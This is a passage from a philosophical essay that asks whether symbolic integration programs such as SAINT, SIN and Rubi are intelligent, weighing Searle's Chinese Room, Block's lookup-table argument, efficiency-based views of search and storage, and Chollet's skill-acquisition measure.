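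Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People pass him more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about stories, and his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. So he concludes that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding.

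According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Neither side clearly wins this exchange. Block points out that Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. Likewise, a system might understand even if the person in it doesn't. Once Searle has memorised everything, the system is part of him instead, but a part can also have properties that the whole lacks, just as his heart weighs less than a kilogram. But Searle is right to ask why we should think that the system understands anything. Its good answers can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether good answers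 are enough for understanding.

The Chinese Room concerns understanding more than intelligence. The man in the room is intelligent, and may need to be to follow the rules, but he doesn't know what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that thirty years after introducing the argument, Searle described its conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality. His conclusion also covers every program, while Block's argument is about one kind of process.

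We can see the difference by replacing the Chinese stories with integrals. Suppose a woman who has never heard of calculus works in the room and doesn't recognise the symbols in the formulas. On Monday, she looks up each formula in an enormous table and copies the answer beside it. On Tuesday, she uses Rubi's rules to rewrite each formula step by step until no integral is left. Her answers are correct on both days. Searle would say the same about both days, because she understands nothing about integrals on either. For Block, the difference between the days may be important, because on Tuesday she works out the answers in steps instead of looking them up.

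Searle says that his adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and he would presumably say the same of Mathematica. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. Even if that view is right, it doesn't help us compare the programs, since it would apply equally to a table, SAINT and Rubi.

### Integrators and richness

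The table the woman uses on Monday is a version of Block's machine. Suppose it covers every formula of up to a hundred symbols, of which there are finitely many. It lists an elementary integral for each formula that has one and "none" for the rest. It doesn't need a tree of replies, because the answer to an integral doesn't depend on earlier questions. Richardson's theorem doesn't rule the table out, because a list of correct answers can exist even if no general method could produce it. Within its limit, the table would outperform Mathematica. But if Block's machine is unintelligent, so is the table, and getting every integral right isn't enough for intelligence.

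None of the real programs is a pure lookup table. Even ITALU had to do some algebra to find the right entry. SAINT's 26 standard forms didn't include x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2), so it combined several substitutions with a division to reach the answer. SIN's derivative-divides method, together with one table entry for the cosine, covers 2x·cos(x²), 3x²·cos(x³), eˣ·cos(eˣ) and infinitely many others, each of which would need its own entry in a pure table.

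So Block's argument doesn't show that SAINT, SIN or Rubi is unintelligent. But producing answers that nobody listed can't be enough for richness, because ELIZA does that too. If someone types "You don't agree with me", ELIZA can reply "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?", which it builds from a pattern by swapping the pronouns. Block still says that ELIZA is totally without intelligence, and that a much bigger bundle of tricks would be too, if the programmers had thought of all the types of question in advance. Rubi's rules are patterns and replacements for types of integral that Rich had thought of in advance, so Rubi may seem to be just a bigger ELIZA.

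Rubi differs from ELIZA in an important way, though. ELIZA's reply doesn't depend on whether anyone disagrees with anyone. If Rubi's rules are correct, each one replaces an integral with an expression equal to it, so Rubi can apply several in a row and still get the right answer. These intermediate steps help solve the problem, which gives Rubi's process a modest kind of richness that a table lacks.

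Block suggested that richness involves abstract principles of problem solving. SAINT divides problems into parts, tries the one that looks easiest, and returns to an earlier alternative if the current one starts to look harder. These principles would be useful for many problems outside calculus. SIN relies more on specific knowledge about integrals, although it sometimes guesses the form of an answer and works out the details. Rubi mostly applies whichever rule fits. By Block's standard, then, SAINT has the richest process and Rubi the poorest, even though SAINT is the weakest of the three programs and Rubi is probably the strongest.

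Rubi would rate as richer if we counted mathematical principles as well. But FriCAS's decision procedure would then be richer still, since it comes from a deep theorem about the form of integrals. It also isn't clear whether that richness belongs to the program or only to the mathematics behind it, and Block's hint is too vague to settle this.

Richness also can't just mean a large amount of processing. Block describes a computer that controls a robot by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. The robot would behave exactly as you would, and the computer would do far more processing than SAINT. Block still thinks the computer is arguably unintelligent, because even when you do philosophy, it only calculates the paths of particles to imitate you. He admits that his argument for this is incomplete, and that our intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. But because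 of this example, he doubts that unintelligent machines with intelligent behaviour have any interesting kind of process in common. If he is right, we can't test whether an integration program is intelligent just by checking that it isn't a lookup table.

### What may still be missing

Block expects every intelligent capacity, including those of humans, to consist of simpler capacities, which are eventually completely mechanical. For someone who agrees with him, the common complaint that an integration program like SAINT only matches patterns and rearranges symbols isn't a good objection. His example is a program that multiplies by repeated addition. To multiply 7 by 3, it starts with 0, then repeatedly adds 7 and reduces the 3 by one until the 3 has become 0. The result is 21, although no single step was a multiplication. In the same way, a system could solve problems intelligently although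 no single step was intelligent.

A better objection is that the programs' principles aren't abstract enough. A student who learns to put a hard problem aside and try an easier one can do this with integrals, essays or a search for lost keys, while SAINT can do it only with integrals. A defender of the mechanism-based view could say that intelligence requires one process that serves many purposes. This would exclude the bundle of three narrow programs that did so well on Legg and Hutter's measure, since only a switch connects its abilities. But the requirement may be too strong, because human minds may also be bundles to some extent. Block mentions that parts of human perception seem to work as separate modules, largely cut off from conscious thought.

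Another possible gap is that the programs have no access to the reasons for their rules. Moses knew that the chain rule justifies derivative-divides, whereas SIN just applies the method. A student who knows the reason can rederive the rule if she forgets it, or adapt it to an unusual problem. We may well admire her partly for this, but the ability-based view can explain that admiration too, because these are things she can do and SIN can't. The same is true of learning, the other half of Block's hint, because a program that learned from its mistakes would eventually solve more integrals.

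To find something that only the mechanism-based view can explain, we have to imagine an integrator that can do all of this and ask whether anything is still missing. Block would say that it still wasn't intelligent if it looked everything up, but his argument would give us no reason to deny that it was intelligent if it worked out its answers from general principles.

To apply this test, we have to know how a system works. We know this for SAINT and Rubi because we can read their rules. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, says that reading ELIZA's code is a very convincing way to show that it can't genuinely communicate, but that this method doesn't work for large language models because their networks are too complicated for anyone to follow. So someone who holds the mechanism-based view might be confident that Rubi lacks the right kind of process, but have to suspend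 judgement about a language model that solves the same integrals.

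## Intelligence as economy of search and storage

Block said that his machine lacked "richness" but couldn't say much about what that was. The efficiency-based view instead defines intelligence by something we can measure, which is how little search, storage or experience a system needs for what it achieves. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had worked on the Logic Theorist, proposed an early version in 1976. In a sentence that Block quotes, they say that the task of intelligence is to prevent search from growing exponentially, which is always a threat.

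### Averting the explosion

For Newell and Simon, a problem consists of a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. To solve ax + b = cx + d for x, one program might try numbers one after another until the two sides agree. Another might subtract cx and b from both sides, then divide by a − c. Newell and Simon count both as searches, because each produces expressions until one passes the test. But the second never produces a useless expression, and they say that it, unlike the first, shows considerable intelligence.

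So a program isn't more intelligent because it searches more, and it isn't unintelligent just because it searches. What matters is how much searching the problem would have required from a program that knew nothing about it. This can be an enormous amount, as we can see by counting the possible sequences of choices:

| Steps | 10 options at each step | 2 options at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 |
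| 6 | 1,000,000 | 64 |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 4,096 |

A program that checks a million sequences a second would need more than eleven days for the trillion sequences at the bottom of the middle column, but only a few thousandths of a second for the 4,096. Rules that eliminate eight of the ten options are therefore very valuable. The work still grows exponentially, however, because each extra step doubles it, and with forty steps there are over a trillion sequences again. The growth disappears only if the rules leave a single option at each step, as in the second way of solving the equation.

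The same arithmetic applies to the program that integrates by writing out every formula and differentiating it. Suppose it uses twenty symbols and tests a million formulas a second. It would take about six days to test every formula with nine symbols, including x·eˣ − eˣ. SAINT needed thirteen subgoals to solve Slagle's example. Its answer has eighteen symbols, counting "arcsin" and "tan" as one each, and testing every formula of that length would take over eight billion years.

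Newell and Simon point out that this kind of saving is possible only if the problem has some pattern to exploit. If the owner of a safe chose the combination at random, one burglar can guess it sooner than another only by luck.

Sometimes the best way to use a pattern is to describe the problem differently. In one of their examples, someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. The missing corners are the same colour, and every domino covers one black square and one white one, so it can't be done, and there is no need to try every arrangement. The student who noticed that each of the 2,022 pieces in the Integration Bee problem contributed 1/3 also avoided working through them one by one, as Mathematica had done.

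### Block's dilemma

Daniel Dennett used this idea against Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. This proposal seems to exclude the string-searching machine while keeping most of the ability-based view.

Block replies that anyone who accepts the amendment has abandoned the ability-based view for the mechanism-based view, because the amendment puts a condition, even if only a minimal one, on the internal processing.

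Anyone who tries to avoid this by stating the condition in terms that we can check from outside, such as answering within a minute and weighing less than a ton, must explain why weight matters. A calculator with a lead case is no worse at thinking than one with a plastic case. If weight matters only because a heavy machine probably contains a huge table, then we are objecting to the table, and Block is right.

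He also presents a dilemma about the word "avert", which could mean postponing the explosion long enough to do the task or avoiding it altogether.

If postponing exponential growth is enough, Block's machine may qualify as intelligent. Block suggests several ways to make it smaller. The conversation could be in Basic English, which has only 850 words. The tree version avoids storing the same openings repeatedly. The machine also doesn't need to converse perfectly, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A fairly small number of trees combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might therefore be enough. These changes wouldn't stop the exponential growth, but Block thinks they might postpone it past the point where the machine converses as well as a person.

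If a system must avoid combinatorial explosion altogether to count as intelligent, people may not qualify. Human thinking may also require exponentially more work as problems get longer, and may succeed only because most of our problems are short. We don't know enough about the brain to rule this out.

The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the explosion to separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones, but it is less of a problem if efficiency comes in degrees. A person and Block's machine might both postpone the explosion for an hour, but the person needs only a human brain to do it. We can say that the person uses far fewer resources without deciding how few are enough.

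The amendment also has to mention storage. The tree version of Block's machine hardly searches, since it only follows one branch after each remark. The combinatorial explosion is in the memory it needs. Block says that the whole point of the machine is to "substitute memory for intelligence".

Block's last objection is that the amendment is ad hoc, because some other unintelligent machine may satisfy it. His example is the computer that calculates the paths of the particles in your body. If it can imitate you for an hour, it can do so for a decade by solving the same equations for longer. The work grows only in proportion to the time, so there is no combinatorial explosion and the amended definition would count the computer as intelligent. Block thinks it arguably isn't, and says the same about a computer that simulates your neurons.

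These examples are less convincing than the table. Many people who think a table of replies is mindless would hesitate to say the same of a simulation of every neuron in someone's brain. The particle computer is also very wasteful, since it must track more than 10²⁷ atoms to produce a conversation that a brain can produce on its own. Someone who thinks efficiency comes in degrees can therefore rate it very low, even though it involves no explosion.

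### How much the size of the table matters

Block estimates the size of his machine by starting from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

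McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a much larger number. He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of common words, and estimates that this still allows about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks. Over fifty exchanges, the tree would have more than 10¹⁸,⁰⁰⁰ branches. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰, which is slightly less than his own figures imply.)

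In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber asked how long a conversation such a machine could handle if only the laws of physics limited its size. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, so every second of conversation multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

Shieber first lets the machine fill the whole universe, with one bit in every cube one Planck length (roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres) wide. It can then handle 36.6 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and so a thousand times larger in volume, the machine would gain another 0.6 seconds. But signals from the far side of the machine would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber requires them to arrive in time for the reply, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius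 of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could handle 5.6 seconds.

Block replies that this doesn't matter, because his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. If "intelligent" just means "able to reply sensibly to anything", then an unintelligent machine that could do this would be a contradiction, however large it was. Block also imagines a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Even if physics forbids this, he says, it doesn't follow that the laws of human psychology do.

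This is a good defence of Block's argument if its target is a definition. But McDermott cites Copeland and Proudfoot, who say that Turing wasn't proposing one. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that did well in his test would in fact be thinking, and a machine that could never exist is no counterexample to that. Newell and Simon's claim is similarly limited to systems whose resources are scarce compared with the problems they face, which excludes Block's machine.

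Shieber goes further and argues that the test itself can show whether a machine meets the extra conditions that critics want to add. If a machine talks sensibly for several minutes, we know from physics that it isn't just retrieving stored conversations, because the store would have to be too large. Size is therefore relevant to what we should believe about a real machine, but not to what the word "intelligent" means.

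Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues more generally that philosophers should take efficiency seriously. He thinks that even when we know something is computable, how efficiently we can compute it is more than a practical question. His examples include the debate about machine thought.

The important difference is how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10³⁰. According to The Kurzweil Library's *How computational complexity will revolutionize philosophy*, Aaronson suggests that a sceptic about machine thought, such as Roger Penrose, could accept that a lookup table is possible in principle and argue from efficiency instead. Both sides would then argue about whether a program of reasonable size could do what people do,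 which is a much better question than whether any program could.

### Is the table an optimised mind?

McDermott doesn't think the table's size shows it is unintelligent. He imagines an intelligent program that talks like Block's aunt. The program repeats one loop: it reads a remark, works out a reply and updates its memory.

Programmers sometimes speed up a program by unrolling a loop, which means writing out its instructions several times so that the computer checks less often whether to repeat them. The conversation lasts only an hour, so the aunt's loop can run only a limited number of times. Software could unroll it completely and replace the work of finding a reply with a long list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, answer that". The result is Block's table, made without anyone having to imagine any conversations. None of these changes affects what the program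 says. McDermott can't find a plausible point at which it stopped being intelligent, so he concludes that we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too.

But small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is decisive. On the efficiency-based view, the program would get slightly less intelligent each time someone added instructions that didn't increase its abilities. It would have been strange to say that Rubi became less intelligent when Norman and Jeffrey wrote out one of its rules as more than a thousand separate cases, but it is less strange to say that a program has become less intelligent by growing to 10¹⁸,⁰⁰⁰ entries.

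The way the table gets its replies is also a problem. To find out what the aunt would say to every possible remark, the software has to run her program on all of them, or do something equivalent. If her program thinks, then it did its thinking while the software was building the table, and the table contains the results. McDermott refuses to consider a table that actors have filled in because it would only record their thoughts, and a recording of the aunt's program seems no different.

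### Measuring compression

If storage counts against a system, we need a way to weigh it against what the system can do. McDermott mentions that in the late 1990s Dowe and Hájek proposed adding a requirement to the Turing test that the program be of reasonable size. To meet it, a program has to compress information about the world instead of listing it, so Block's table would fail.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns a similar idea into a formula. The intelligence density of a system S is

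I(S) = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce, and C is the length of its program and data in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one is practically no help in predicting another.

Choi's main example is multiplication. A table for multiplying single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits. Its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.0095. A 100 × 100 table has 10,000 entries and, at the same 7 bits each, takes 70,000 bits. The method taught at school needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, which makes 800 bits in all. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers (allowing leading zeros), so the method's density is about 6.64n/800.

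| System | Stored bits | Pairs it can multiply | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 table | 700 | 100 | 0.0095 |
| 100 × 100 table | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.00019 |
| Carrying method, 1 digit | 800 | 100 | 0.0083 |
| Carrying method, 2 digits | 800 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| Carrying method, 10 digits | 800 | 10²⁰ | 0.083 |

Choi prints 0.00005 for the large table, but the formula gives 0.00019. Products up to 9,801 need about 14 bits each, which would reduce the density to about 0.0001. These corrections do not change the order.

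For single digits, the small table is slightly denser than the carrying method, because the rules for carrying are no use there. For two digits, the method is nearly ninety times as dense as the large table. The method's density keeps growing as the numbers get longer, while a table's density shrinks as the table gets bigger. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its outputs increase without limit while its description stays the same length, and only "memorizes" if its description has to grow with the number of outputs. For a version of Block's machine that holds 100-word conversations, Choi calculates a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

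The absolute densities are hard to take seriously as a measure of intelligence. Choi puts the brain's storage at about 10¹⁴ bits. A person who multiplies ten-digit numbers on paper would then have a density of less than 10⁻¹², far below that of the 800-bit method she uses. Choi answers that anything able to do many things will have a low density in any one subject, and that knowing depends on whether the density keeps growing. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use the density itself to judge who is better at multiplication, or more intelligent.

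The formula also leaves out time. The program that integrates by trying every formula could be very short, and given unlimited time it would find an integral for every function that has an elementary one. It knows integration by Choi's criterion, but it is about as unintelligent as a program can be by Newell and Simon's. A table needs almost no search but an enormous amount of storage. A measure that counts only search or only storage will give a high score to a system that uses far too much of the other.

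### Deep Blue

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it could examine about 200 million chess positions a second. Newell and Simon had reported that even the strongest human players seldom explore more than a hundred branches before choosing a move. Good players need so few because they recognise what kind of position they are in. Newell and Simon estimated that a master has learned about 50,000 patterns.

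They also thought that brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess, although no theory ruled it out. Deep Blue showed that they had underestimated what fast hardware could do. But this doesn't refute their account of intelligence, which would let us say that Kasparov played more intelligently than Deep Blue even in the games he lost.

Deep Blue was more selective than its speed suggests. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead for each side means considering 35¹² sequences, or more than 10¹⁸. At 200 million a second, going through them all would take over 500 years. Deep Blue could look that far ahead in minutes because it skipped nearly all of them. For example, once a chess program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already considered, it doesn't need to look at the other replies to that move. In the best case, this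 technique, called alpha-beta pruning, would leave fewer than four billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in under twenty seconds.

So Deep Blue's search was far less economical than Kasparov's, but far more economical than trying everything. The comparison with Kasparov is a little unfair, because his hundred branches are only the ones he considered consciously, and his brain may have done a great deal of work to recognise the position.

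McDermott defended Deep Blue in a newspaper article shortly after the match. He thought it had a little intelligence in a very narrow area, and compared denying that it thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Searle took the opposite view in 1999, using a version of his Chinese Room in which the symbols represent chess positions and moves. The man in the room plays good chess without knowing it. Searle argued that neither the man nor Deep Blue is thinking about chess.

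The amount of search doesn't matter to Searle's argument. If Deep Blue had examined only three positions before each move, the symbols would have meant just as little to it. McDermott's comparison supports the idea that a machine can think differently from us, but it doesn't show that waste is irrelevant. An aeroplane that burned a thousand times as much fuel would still be flying, but on the efficiency-based view, a program that does a million times as much work as a person may not be thinking, at least if thinking is a matter of degree.

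### Where the integration programs fall

SIN improves on SAINT by Newell and Simon's standard, because it solved slightly more problems with less search. The improvement was modest, since SAINT had generated few unnecessary subgoals on most problems. The two programs are much closer to each other than either is to the program that would take eight billion years on Slagle's example. But the difference between them would probably be larger on harder integrals, where SAINT's wasted work seemed to increase.

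SIN searched less because it contained more knowledge about integration. Storing that knowledge offset only a small part of the reduction in search, since a method as short as derivative-divides replaces a great deal of search.

It is harder to say whether Rubi's 6,700 rules are worth storing. They let it solve integrals quickly without exploring alternatives, but Rich sometimes needed hundreds of them for a single family of integrals. FriCAS uses a much more general procedure, which may require a huge amount of algebra. To rank the two, we would have to decide how many stored rules are worth one avoided calculation, and neither Newell and Simon nor Choi explains how.

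A bare table does worst. If formulas can contain up to a hundred symbols from a set of twenty, there are more than 10¹³⁰ of them. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The program that tries every formula is equally useless for long integrals, but its few lines of code don't grow with the length of the problem. The table would need new entries for every symbol added to the maximum length, and its existing entries wouldn't help with the longer problems.

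## Skill written in by programmers and skill acquired by learning

A table of integrals gets all its answers from whoever filled it in. People often say much the same about programs that aren't tables, e.g. that SAINT only shows how intelligent Slagle was. Ada Lovelace made this complaint in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can only do what we know how to order it to do. Turing quotes her in his 1950 paper on machine thought.

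Turing considers two versions of Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replies that no one can be certain that their own original work didn't just develop from what their teachers taught them, or follow from well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. He replies that machines frequently surprise him, often because he has been careless in calculating what they will do. He thinks people underestimate this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

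### SAINT's surprising step

SAINT surprised Slagle by integrating x·e^(x²) with a better substitution than he expected. The obvious substitution is u = x², which leaves ½e^u to integrate. SAINT almost certainly used u = e^(x²) instead. Its derivative is 2x·e^(x²), twice the integrand, so only the constant ½ is left to integrate. The result is u/2, or ½e^(x²).

Slagle had written the rule that allows this. Both x² and e^(x²) pass its test for when a substitution is worth trying, but Slagle apparently hadn't noticed that e^(x²) does. This illustrates Turing's point, since a person can write a rule without seeing what it implies for a particular integral.

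But surprise is a poor test of intelligence. A program that prints random digits is surprising too, and a more patient programmer could have predicted SAINT's step. The example is more useful for separating Slagle's contribution from the program's. Slagle decided that substitutions of this kind were worth trying, but he didn't think of using this one here.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence his string-searching machine exhibits "is that of its programmers". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters by relaying each one's moves to the other. He deserves no credit for the moves, or even for the trick, which he read about in a comic book. More generally, Block argues that a performance is misleading to the extent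 that it merely echoes the intelligence of another system.

He doesn't think this is true of every machine that people design. If we ever build an intelligent machine, he expects we will do so by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, perhaps based on general principles. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents worked hard to produce it.

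By this standard, some of SAINT's performance is an echo, such as when it returns log x as the integral of 1/x, an answer that Slagle knew and stored. Its solution to x·e^(x²) isn't an echo in the same way, because SAINT applied a general rule to a problem whose solution Slagle hadn't stored. The same is true of the cotangent detour, which nobody would have stored on purpose. Rubi is harder to classify because it combines its rules in ways that Rich can't have foreseen for every integral, but he had already done much of the work by writing hundreds of rules for a single family.

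The complaint about programmers also confuses deserving credit for a design with having an ability. An engineer deserves credit for designing a crane, but the crane lifts the load, and it can lift far more than the engineer can. Likewise, Mathematica can solve integrals that many of the people who wrote it can't, so it would be odd to say that the ability belongs to them. Someone could still deny that this ability amounts to intelligence, but they would need a reason other than that people designed it.

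Block holds that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident. A SAINT that arose by accident would divide up problems and choose among them exactly as the actual program does, so whatever we decide about the intelligence of one should apply to the other. A program's history therefore matters mainly as a clue to whether it contains stored answers or something more general.

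### Evolution and teaching

People don't invent most of what they know about integration either. A student learns the chain rule from a teacher, who learned it from someone else, and her ability to learn it comes from evolution. An outside source isn't enough to make a skill someone else's, because then the student's skill would belong to her teachers.

Evolution, unlike a programmer, isn't intelligent, so we can't say that a person's intelligence is really evolution's. But this difference doesn't seem to matter. If parents could choose genes that would make their daughter good at mathematics, she would still be the one who was good at it.

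A more important difference, according to the AI researcher François Chollet in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is that a person has to acquire nearly all her mathematical skill during her life, whereas SAINT had all of its skill from the start. Evolution adds information to our genes very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. It can therefore give us a sense of objects, small numbers and space, but not integration by parts.

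Teaching can also leave a student with little more than ten memorised solutions to repeat. A student who has instead learned how to approach a new kind of problem can go on to learn things her teacher never taught her. We are more inclined to credit the teacher for the first student's performance. Chollet bases his account of intelligence on this distinction.

### Buying skill

Chollet considers an engineer who works out how to solve an IQ test question and writes the solution as a program. He says "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". In his view, the program is no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it. The engineer could do the same for a vast range of other problems, but the program contains only the solution to this one.

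This claim is stronger than Block's, and the comparison with paper goes too far because, unlike a written proof, SAINT can be given a new problem and solve it. Chollet would reply that SAINT still can't learn to do anything Slagle didn't prepare it for.

Learning from examples isn't enough for Chollet either. He imagines a program that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything unfamiliar. His real example of skill without flexibility is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version,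 with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Developers can give a program skill by writing in knowledge or by supplying more training data. SAINT and Rubi got their skill the first way, and neural networks that learned to integrate from millions of examples may have got theirs the second way. In both cases, Chollet thinks we can infer little about a program's intelligence from its skill until we know how much knowledge and data it was given.

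### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the final test is from its training. This is a version of the efficiency-based view that counts experience instead of search. His formula, slightly simplified, is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

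The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and ω is how much we value reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, or a particular course of training. The sum includes only those that bring the system up to level θ, and p(C) is the probability of each.
- P stands for priors. It is the fraction of a good solution that the system's initial state already contains.
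- E is experience, the amount of relevant and new information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale.
- GD, or generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of a good solution that is still missing if we combine the system's initial state with the simplest program that does perfectly on the training problems.

Chollet measures these fractions by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate the exact values.

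Suppose the shortest program that integrates well enough takes 10,000 bits. A fixed integrator contains all 10,000 from the start. A quick learner starts with 2,000 bits of relevant knowledge, gets another 2,000 from worked examples, and supplies the other 6,000 by generalising. A slow learner starts with the same knowledge but needs 6,000 bits from examples. All three end up equally good at integration.

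| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed integrator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The fixed integrator scores zero on integration because it contained the whole solution from the start. The score may be slightly above zero, since even an instruction to copy the program takes a few bits. Making the program better at integration doesn't raise its score, because the improvement would also be there from the start. On every other task, it never reaches the required level however long we train it, so no curriculum counts and the score is again zero.

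Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces, and he attributes skill only to the programs. By this distinction, SAINT is a skill program and Slagle is the intelligent system that produced it, so SAINT is the wrong kind of thing to measure for intelligence.

The measure also gives zero to the bundle of three narrow programs that beat the generalist on Legg and Hutter's scale, because programmers had to write in each of its skills. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for every possible agent. He thinks we have to choose a range of tasks first, and that for now the only sensible range is the tasks that matter to people.

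### The adult who has stopped learning

An elderly judge might not have taken in a new idea for twenty years but still decide difficult cases well. Most people would call her intelligent. But if intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, it seems she is no longer intelligent.

Chollet has a partial answer. If the judge's cases are really difficult, each is probably new in some way, and she has to adapt what she knows to fit it. His definition covers this short-term adaptation as well as learning over years. In his framework, someone who works out how to handle an unfamiliar case acquires a small new skill, even if she forgets it within a week.

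This answer doesn't work if the cases are difficult only for other people. Suppose the judge has seen so many that she can now decide them all from experience, without adapting. It would be strange for Chollet to reply that her decisions show how intelligent she used to be, when she understands every argument put to her and can explain where each one goes wrong. It seems more natural to say that learning is one part of intelligence and using what one has learned is another.

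Chollet's treatment of prior knowledge is also odd when applied to people. A child born with a complete understanding of calculus would amaze us, but his formula would give her a score of zero for calculus. The formula is designed to stop programmers from getting credit for a machine's built-in knowledge, which isn't a concern here because nobody programmed the child.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Both points seem right. Chollet says that his definition isn't the "one true" one, and that he wants it to be useful for research on flexible machines. A score of zero therefore shows that SAINT lacks something important that people have, but not that it has no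 intelligence in any ordinary sense of the word.

### A program that took IQ tests

Legg and Hutter warned that a program made of separate routines could get a respectable IQ score. Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe had already written such a program. Their paper *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) describes about 960 lines of Perl code, which they tried on twelve tests.

The program looks for keywords to identify the type of question. If it finds "next", "sequence" and some numbers, for example, it checks whether the numbers follow a common pattern, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. For a question that asks for letters to complete one word and start another, it tries possibilities from a word list by brute force. Sanghi and Dowe couldn't present some questions to the program, such as those with pictures. If such a question had n possible answers,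 they gave the program 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing.

The program's IQ scores averaged 96.27, close to the human average of 100. Its scores on eight tests from a book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck ranged from 95 to 112.5, but it scored only 59 and 60 on two other tests. It did best on tests with a lot of mathematics and logic, and worst on those that relied on language and general knowledge.

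Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand. For instance, they had to change "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt" so that the program could look for the two missing letters. They admit that a small change in a question's wording could make the program fail. They had also left out several common types of question, including number grids and odd-one-out questions. The program's score therefore depended partly on human help during the test, as well as on its code.

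Sanghi and Dowe say that some people might conclude that their program is intelligent, but they also suggest that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence. The examiner reads out a fixed list of questions, whereas a judge in Turing's test can follow up on an answer. Chollet's account suggests instead that an IQ test tells us something about a person because nobody has written a method into her for each type of question, whereas Sanghi and Dowe wrote such methods into their program.

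Eight years later, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to build a machine that could take IQ tests, but doubted that anyone would try soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) replied that someone already had, with a program far smaller than Deep Blue.

### Brute force in the first ARC contest

Chollet designed a test that should be much harder to prepare for. In each task of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one task, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The tasks require only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that Chollet thinks people are born with. Each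 task has a different rule, and some tasks are secret, so that programmers can't write the solutions into their programs.

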